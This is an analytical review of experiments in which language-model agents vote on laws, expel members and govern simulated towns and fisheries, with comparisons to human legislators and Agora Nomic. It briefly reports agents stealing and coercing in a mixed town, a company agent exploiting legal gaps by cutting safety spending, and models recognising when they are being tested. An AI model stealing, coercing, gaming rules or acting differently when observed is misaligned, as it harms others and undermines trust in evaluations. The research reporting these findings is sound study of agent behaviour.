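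Most voters noticed the removal. The summary on the ballot mentioned it, and 66.7% of voters who saw the summary of the deferred law mentioned it in their reasons. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full code, 80.0% did. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B voted for the law every time they described the removal. GPT-5.4 Nano described the removal in 95% of its reasons and never voted for the law in those cases.

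### Did the voters react to the law or to the ballot?

Rehm concludes that the form of a choice influences what agents legislate more than their ethical beliefs do. The gap between 8% and 55% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because changing the trigger also changes what the law does. The immediate version removes an agent today, while the deferred version removes nobody unless the stock falls to ten fish, and then removes whoever is short at that point. A person can consistently oppose dismissing a colleague today and support a rule about whom to dismiss in a crisis.

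Rehm ran a better test of presentation in a follow-up that kept the law the same and changed only the ballot. It separated the timing of the removal from the naming of the victim.

| Removal | Agent at risk | Approval, not named | Approval, named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Another agent | 16.0% | 14.8% |
| Immediate | The voter | 14.0% | 3.8% |
| Deferred | Another agent | 56.1% | 50.6% |
| Deferred | The voter | 53.8% | 15.3% |

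Agents were much less likely to support a removal when they were named as the target, but naming another agent made little difference on average. When no agent was named, voters approved their own removal about as often as another agent's. However, every ballot listed each agent's last catch and savings, so a voter could have worked out that it was the one short of fish.

The agents could evidently describe what the law did without working out that it applied to them, so an agent's explanation of its vote may show only that it can describe a rule, not that it can apply the rule to facts. The result for the deferred law has another possible explanation. An agent short of fish at the time of the vote might catch enough before the stock fell to ten, so the line naming that agent may have made its removal seem more certain than it was. This explanation doesn't apply to the immediate law, but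 so few voters supported that law that naming could lower its approval by only about ten points.

Votes in the replay also depended on how a law was presented, an effect unrelated to removal. Approval of the harmless immediate law fell from 80.4% to 39.7% when voters saw code instead of a summary, though the law itself did the same thing. Some caution about code is sensible, since a law can contain mistakes that its summary leaves out, as the supposed lottery did. But if votes change this much with the format of the ballot, a pass rate from one simulation can't be treated as a measure of the agents' preferences.

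### Duty, procedure and longer reasoning

In a separate experiment, Rehm held the law fixed and added a short note to some ballots. The law removed one named agent, either the voter or another. Without a note, 4% of voters agreed to their own removal when fish were abundant, 8% under duress and 34% under fatal scarcity, so they were more willing to go when it would help the others survive. Under fatal scarcity, a note on communal duty raised the share to 91%, and one on self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. The duty note also praised hard decisions to remove members and promised a reward, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper bound on what framing can do.

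A note on procedure is more relevant to legal reasoning. It permitted removing another agent only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, none of which existed in the case. With this note, approval for removal fell from 50.0% to 22.5%. A note that the removed agent would not survive had a smaller effect, lowering approval to 39.6%.

More than a fifth of voters still approved a removal that the stated procedure didn't permit. They weren't necessarily wrong, because the note leaves open whether a new law could override the procedure. In Nomic, that would depend on whether the procedural rule was immutable.

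Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, had opposite effects with and without the procedural note. Under fatal scarcity, seven models approved 34 of 70 removals without extended reasoning and 53 of 70 with it. When the ballot included the procedural note, extended reasoning lowered approvals from 30 to 18. That drop could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects is statistically clear. Extended reasoning made the models more willing to remove someone when the group needed it, but not when the procedure forbade it.

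When adopted rules took effect, the share of groups that survived fatal scarcity without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and the share of proposals that passed rose from 24% to 62%. Groups adopted 47 of 156 proposed laws to remove members, compared with five of 147 before, though 29 of the 47 came from GPT-5.4 Nano. All 11 groups that survived without starvation removed members. Groups with any survivors at the end had about two agents left on average.

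Giving the group a treasury of 100 units at the start produced the same success rate, 27.5%, but this time ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. The agents still had to pass laws to distribute the money, and only 6% of their proposals were to remove a member, compared with 23% in the standard games. The agents were thus much less willing to expel one another when they had an alternative.

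### Rules from a vote and rules from a search

Rehm compared the agents' laws with having no laws. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) made the same comparison and also tested agents' laws against rules from an automated search. Six agents running OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B gathered resources on a grid, contributed to a common fund or traded goods. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminated the weakest performer.

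Some groups had no rules. Others started with a blank rulebook and voted on amendments every ten turns, by simple majority and without debate. A third set received a fixed rulebook that a model had developed by repeatedly revising the rules and testing them in simulated games. The score in the table combines productivity and survival, with a deduction for conflict. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

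| Game | No rules | Rules from a vote | Rules from a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Common fund, contributions × 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Trading | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Common fund, contributions × 1 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Common fund, contributions × 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

In the common-fund game, each agent receives ten tokens a round and decides how many to contribute. The program multiplies the contributions and divides the result equally among the agents. With a multiplier of 1.5 and six agents, a contributed token earns the group 1.5 tokens but returns only 0.25 to the contributor, so each agent gains by letting the others contribute. Under the searched rulebook, agents were to contribute all ten tokens and spend one token punishing anyone who contributed less.

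At a multiplier of 0.75, every contribution destroys value, but the searched rulebook still required contributions, and the groups using it did worst. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-government adapts better to changed incentives. But the voting groups never had to adapt, because each played under one multiplier throughout and wrote its rules for it. The study therefore compares new rules with outdated ones. A fairer test would be to change the multiplier halfway through a game and see whether the agents repeal the rules they adopted for the old one.

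No voting group adopted a rule under which agents would pay to punish each other. Niranjani and colleagues report that nobody proposed such a rule, and attribute this to the groups' reluctance to legislate sanctions against their own members. However, 29 of the 30 groups adopted other penalties, such as automatic deductions for low contributions. Ten of the 30 were trading groups, whose members had no way to pay to punish anyone. The published breakdown covers only adopted rules, which can leave out a lot. Rehm's agents, for example, proposed hundreds of removals but passed very few.

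Punishment may not explain the searched rulebook's success in the common-fund game either. The conflict score there, which measures tokens spent on punishment, was zero in every run. Agents may have complied because of the threat of punishment, or the instruction to contribute ten tokens may have been enough. Running the rulebook without its punishment rule would show which.

The searched rules had another advantage in that they relied less on enforcement. The program didn't enforce either rulebook, so a rule could work only if the agents read it and complied. Agents can follow an instruction such as "Contribute ten tokens", but a rule that "automatically" deducts tokens from low contributors does nothing unless something carries out the deduction. Many of the agents' rules depended on an enforcer that didn't exist. The type of enforcement can also matter. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood,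 Robinson and Ewin, 2026) found that in a simulated town of Grok agents, blocking prevented crimes, while sanctions didn't change the offenders' behaviour.

The search method comes from *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, ICML 2026). In a shorter version of the grid game, the rulebook found by the search scored 0.556, compared with 0.332 for one written by Claude 4.5 Opus and 0.249 for three general rules about being helpful, harmless and honest. The top rule in the search's rulebook was to deposit needed resources immediately. Agents following that rulebook spent 0.9% of their actions on messages and gifts, compared with 62.2% under the three general rules, where agents often announced their plans when they could have been working.

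Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the objective, but in the prompt they published, they describe the game without the scoring formula and say there is "no explicit winner". Claude also had only one attempt, while the search had 30 rounds of revision with feedback on the score. The result is good evidence that testing and revising rules helps, but not that models are poor legislators. No agent voted on the rulebook the search produced, so the experiment doesn't show whether a group would have adopted it.

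### Laws from separate legislators

*Law in Silico* simulates four months in an isolated town with a company and three workers. The company tries to maximise its profit, and the workers can negotiate, strike or sue. A separate legislative module periodically reviews the lawsuits and creates, changes or removes laws. Other modules judge cases and set penalties, and a "Game Master" decides the consequences of each action. DeepSeek-Chat plays every role.

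The court can't punish conduct that no law prohibits, so the company has a reason to look for gaps. When the legislature closed one loophole, the company cut costs another way, such as by spending less on safety. NomicLaw couldn't have produced this behaviour, because its laws never restricted anyone. The company's switch is some evidence that an agent can adjust its plans to what the law covers, though the model that played the company also decided what the law meant and what happened next.

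The workers' welfare averaged 67.5 with a developing legal system and 58.8 without one, over six runs of each. If the published standard deviations describe differences between runs, the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The design also built in some improvement, because the legislative module had to check whether the law sufficiently protected the agents who brought lawsuits.

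The effect of corruption was clearer. In one setting, any ruling or law that favoured the workers had a 70% chance of being replaced by one that favoured the company. The company then filed an average of 4.3 lawsuits per run, up from 0.8, while the workers filed 3.7, down from 7.0, apparently because both sides learned that the courts favoured the company.

Using separate legislators avoids the conflict of interest in Rehm's fishery, where agents vote on their own expulsion, but it doesn't show whether the agents bound by a law would accept it. A researcher could combine the two designs by having a panel of agents that don't fish vote on the fishery's removal laws. If the panel approved most of them, the laws probably failed in the fishery because the fishers had a stake in the outcome. If the panel rejected them too, the cause would more likely be the laws themselves or a general reluctance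 to expel anyone.

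## How far do the results carry over to newer models and to human lawmaking?

Results from Nomic experiments might carry over to stronger models, to agents that do real work under shared rules, or to human legislators. Each inference needs its own evidence, because even a voting habit found in every language model might not appear in a human parliament.

### Stronger models

NomicLaw's ten models were all open-weight, and some were already old when Hota and Jokinen published. Llama2, which came second, dates from 2023. Newer models probably lack some of these models' weaknesses. Hota and Jokinen had to exclude rounds with malformed text, but a year later the agents in Rehm's fishery routinely wrote valid laws in Python. Clumsy drafting is also likely to become less common.

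Effects of incentives may last longer. NomicLaw's scoring rewards deadlock, so a model that understands the scoring better has more reason to vote for itself. Rehm found that presentation strongly affected models from 2026, and that extended reasoning changed how those models voted without making them consistently stricter or more lenient.

The largest test of self-government by newer models shows how much they differ. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model and the fifth mixed all four, with the same roles, rules and starting conditions in every town. The agents could vote to add articles to a constitution, spend shared resources or expel a member, and a proposal needed 70% approval. Agents that ran out of energy died. The crime counts below come from Huxiu's *239个AI Agent在加州社区实验四周并形成自组织社交与章程*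 (2026), a Chinese news report on experiments of this kind.

| Town | Votes in favour of proposals | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Between 55% and 85% | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | High, on few proposals | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | No votes cast | 2 | 0 |
| All four models | Around 55% | 352 | 3 |

Each row describes one run, though Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs ended in broadly the same way. All four models are newer than those in NomicLaw, so knowing that a model is newer is not enough to predict how a group will govern itself.

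The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% were in favour. At most eight votes were against, so at least 50 proposals met no opposition. Akkil and colleagues class approval above 85% as rubber-stamping, although they take the number of votes as a sign of real engagement. Romero, by contrast, found that larger models leaned towards restrictive voting. In Rehm's fishery, where two of the eight models were also Claude models, groups passed only about a quarter of their proposals. How readily a model approves rules therefore seems to depend heavily on what voters would lose under them.

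Claude agents committed no crimes in a town of their own, but in the mixed town some stole and coerced others. Group size can't explain the change, because every town had ten agents, a control that NomicLaw lacked. The cause may still have been circumstances rather than the other models as such. According to Huxiu, one Claude agent stole twice from an agent that had burned down its home, and nobody had burned anything in the Claude town.

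Stronger models may also be better at recognising an experiment. Huxiu describes a September 2026 audit of 576 social simulations from 350 papers. Models shown the instructions from these simulations identified what the researchers were testing in 65.2% of cases. About half of the prompts contained restrictions that could shape or predetermine the result. When the auditors reran five representative experiments without these problems, the reported group behaviour often disappeared or reversed. An agent that recognises that a study is about cooperation may vote for other agents' proposals for that reason alone. Researchers could check whether a model recognises the experiment by asking it what the instructions are meant to test.

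### Agents at work under shared rules

Most agents in real use don't write the rules they work under. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) includes the hosting platform's rules in its definition of what makes a collection of agents a society. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, the platform sets the rules. Agents fetch instructions from it every 30 minutes, and *Form Without Function* (2026) records that a new rules file appeared during the study, with limits on posting rates and on what new agents could do.

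Agents on Moltbook react to each other's conduct. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts with risky instructions were more likely than others to attract replies that enforced a norm, though a disapproving reply does not impose a penalty. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which some of 100 agents protested when others broke the rules, but had no means of enforcing them.

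Open populations may also coordinate much less than a small group that has to vote every round. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites a success rate of 6.7% for cooperative tasks on Moltbook.

The closest real case to Nomic is the Agent Village of June 2026, in which 239 residents of Edge Esmeralda, a temporary community in California, each had a personal agent for four weeks. According to Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, the agents wrote 469 public forum posts and worked on a "living constitution". They also allocated a community treasury on the residents' behalf, funding proposals that included 3D printer material, a medical imaging study and a bucket hat. The treasury held $10,000, according to nsnodes' *digest 25*. Huxiu's account of the constitution mentions no vote to adopt it and no penalty for breaking it, so it may have been closer to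 a discussion document than to law.

In one of the village's forum discussions, according to Huxiu, two agents appeared to be talking to each other, but both posts came from one account. The experiments avoid this problem because the program gives each agent one vote. In an open community, somebody has to decide who counts as a voter before a threshold means anything. For example, a proposal supported by six of ten voters fails under a 70% rule, but if one supporter registers four extra names, it passes with ten votes out of 14.

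The village's agents also represented people, who could reject what their agents arranged. The agents suggested 572 introductions, and both residents accepted in 147 cases, about the rate one would expect if each resident independently accepted half. NomicLaw's agents represent nobody, so no one can tell them that they have misjudged someone's interests.

Proposals for governing agents usually prevent the agents from freely changing some of the rules. In *AgentCity* (2026), agents with different owners write and amend rules as programs on a blockchain, but people write the foundational rules and the agents can't change them. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) proposes higher rules for agents that deal with matters such as energy tariffs and room temperatures. These rules would be harder to amend than ordinary ones, and a separate system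 would enforce them and have to give the agents' owners reasons and a way to appeal. Rehm's fishery, with its fixed limits and automatic enforcement, resembles these designs more than Suber's game does. Designers of such systems have more reason to leave out full self-amendment than any other part of Nomic.

### Human legislators

Researchers can measure how well models predict what people think and do, at least for one person or group at a time. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held et al., 2026) tested 85 models that shared a design but differed in size and training compute. The models predicted how different groups would answer the World Values Survey and what people would choose in psychology experiments. They also predicted Americans' answers to a 2019 survey from the same people's earlier answers.

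Prediction error fell with more computation on all three tasks, roughly as

log *L* = *β* log *C* + *α*

where *L* is the error, *C* the computation and *β* a negative number. Computation accounted for 97% of the variation in error between models on behaviour, 88% on forecasting and 85% on opinions.

Despite these trends, faithful simulation may still be far off on some tasks. Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 existing models with up to 70 billion parameters. The best forecast 65% of the later survey answers correctly, and reaching 70% would take over 1,000 times more computation. For opinions in Myanmar, they estimate that 83 times more computation would reduce the error from 0.48 to about zero. That estimate assumes the error falls by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in computation. Under the formula above, the error would fall by a fixed proportion instead, and with their slope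 of −0.25 about a third of it would remain.

Progress also varied between populations. Differences in general ability explained 60% of the variation in how well models predicted Canadian opinions but only 6% for Pakistani opinions. Pakistan appears much less often in training text. A simulated Pakistani assembly might therefore improve little as models become more capable in general.

Scale alone is unlikely to improve models' performance much on about a third of the behavioural tasks. Some of these involve risk aversion, which matters when people choose a voting rule. Suppose majority voting gives a group a 60% chance of gaining 20 points and a 40% chance of losing 15, while unanimity guarantees it 4. A player who cares only about the average would prefer majority voting, which is worth 6 points on average, but a more cautious player might prefer unanimity. If models misjudge human caution,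 a simulated convention could choose a different constitution than people would, even if the models correctly predicted people's opinions on every policy.

Ziems and colleagues tested models only on multiple-choice tasks, with no interaction between them. The models were base models, which haven't had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. That training tends to narrow the range of a model's answers, so five copies of an assistant are likely to disagree less than five people would. The results are therefore no evidence that a group of agents can simulate a legislature, and the researchers give several reasons why such a simulation might fail.

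Models have had some success at predicting how real legislators vote. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) gave models descriptions of individual members. Its predictions scored 0.793 on a measure where 1 is perfect, according to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026). But predicting a vote on a finished bill is easier than predicting which bill a parliament will write, and knowing a member's party already helps a lot in predicting their vote. The same review cites a study in which debates between models drifted towards left-leaning positions even when the models had opposing identities. That drift would distort a simulation of a whole debate more than a prediction of one vote.

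The games also leave out much of what influences legislators. Suppose NomicLaw's agents adopt a rule that carmakers always pay for injuries. No carmaker threatens to close a factory in a member's district, no court strikes the rule down, and no agency has to find the money to enforce it. Voters can't remove the members who supported the rule, and members can't postpone its costs until after an election, because a game ends after five rounds on the same case. *Law in Silico* has courts and Rehm's fishery has enforcement, but neither has elections.

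*PoliticalSim* (2026) adds many of the missing parts. Its bills go through a committee that can stop them, briefings from interest groups and negotiations over the budget. Interest groups can offer contributions to individual legislators before the vote. However, some of the behaviour one might hope to observe is written into the prompts. Legislators elected by a district are instructed to consider its interests as well as their party's position, and those elected from a party list are instructed to consider the party's position. If district legislators then defied their parties more often, the instructions alone could explain this. A better test of the electoral system would give both kinds of legislator the same instructions and let voters remove them from office.

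### Agora's players as a comparison group

Human Nomic players are easier to compare with agents than legislators are, because they play a similar game. Agora's records go back to 1993. By 26 December 2025, its proposal numbers had reached 9273 and it had 146 rules in force, only 12 more than ais523 counted in 2009 (Agora Nomic, *The Short Logical Ruleset*, 2025). The longer *The Full Logical Ruleset* (Agora Nomic, 2025) also lists each rule's amendments, often with their authors, and notes judgments on what the rule means.

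Some judgments concern the puzzles that Suber built into the game. In a 1995 case, the judge ruled that players must obey the rules even if no rule requires it, which is close to what the German philosopher told Suber. In a 2007 case, the judge ruled that the game runs on the rules in force at the time, as Hart argued against Ross. Researchers could give a model the facts of a dispute and the rules from that date, then compare its answer and reasons with the judge's. Where the model and the judge disagree, a person would have to check both, since Agora's judges can be wrong too.

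Voting behaviour is harder to compare. Agora's players are volunteers who often enjoy loopholes, and Agora Nomic tells newcomers that "scams are generally allowed" if they cause little disruption. An agent that declines to exploit a loophole may understand the rules as well as a player who uses it. The players also have days to consider a vote, and many have known each other for years.

The archive is public, so models may have read it in training and may remember a ruling instead of working it out. Using only disputes that arose after a model's training would avoid this. Players are still adding material, and the highest number of any passed proposal rose by 24 in the last eight weeks before the December rulebook. A researcher could also compare a model's accuracy on old and new disputes. If the model matched 90% of the old rulings and 65% of the new ones, memory would be a likely cause,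 though the new disputes might just be harder. But players may have used AI to write some of the recent texts, so the records least likely to be in a model's memory are also less certain to be written by humans.

Whether an AI could join Agora as a player depends on how one reads the rules. An older version limited persons to "any organism" generally capable of originating and communicating independent thoughts. The players appear to have dropped the limit to organisms in February 2021, through an amendment called "We the People". In the December 2025 text, a person is any entity that is or ever was "able to willingly communicate original ideas". The November 2025 rulebook lists five judgments under this rule, none of them about an AI player. A judge would have to decide whether a model communicates willingly, whether its ideas are original, and perhaps whether five copies of it are five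 persons or one.

### Testing draft rules before people decide

A simulation could help people draft rules even if the agents don't behave as people would. A group could simulate two versions of a voting procedure hundreds of times before adopting either, which would be impractical with its own members. If the runs show that the word "majority" becomes ambiguous once abstention is allowed, the drafters can confirm the problem by reading the text, whether or not people would have voted as the agents did.

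Simulations can also help people practise lawmaking. In Agora, an MIT Media Lab project unrelated to the game, people draft a minimum-wage policy and revise it in response to simulated workers. A model predicts the workers' reactions from interviews with 90 real workers and cites clips from the recordings, so users can check a prediction against what the person said. The predictions matched the interviewees' beliefs with 85% accuracy.

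That accuracy may be enough to reveal an objection the drafter had overlooked, but not to settle a close vote. Suppose 50 of the 90 workers support a policy, 40 oppose it, and the model gets 13 of them wrong. If all 13 are supporters counted as opponents, the majority of 50 becomes a minority of 37. Such one-sided errors are a realistic worry, given the drift in simulated debates.

A comparison between two drafts is also hard to validate. *SocioVerse2* (2026) points out that "what if" simulations can't be checked against a real outcome, because the alternative never happened. The difference between two simulated policies holds only under the model's assumptions. Repeating the comparison with several models and differently worded prompts would show whether one draft consistently does better, but models that learned from similar text could all be wrong in the same way.

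Choosing drafts by how many agents accept them could also produce a rule that passes because it decides nothing. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes agents that each represented one person and ranked possible consensus statements. The method tended to favour bland statements that nobody objected to but that might not be useful.

The case for simulation is stronger when the rules are for AI agents rather than people. Kumar and colleagues searched for rulebooks by testing them on the kind of agent that would follow them, so they didn't need to assume that models behave like people. A company could test the rules for its team of agents in the same way, provided it used the same models, tools and incentives as in the real work and repeated the test whenever any of them changed.
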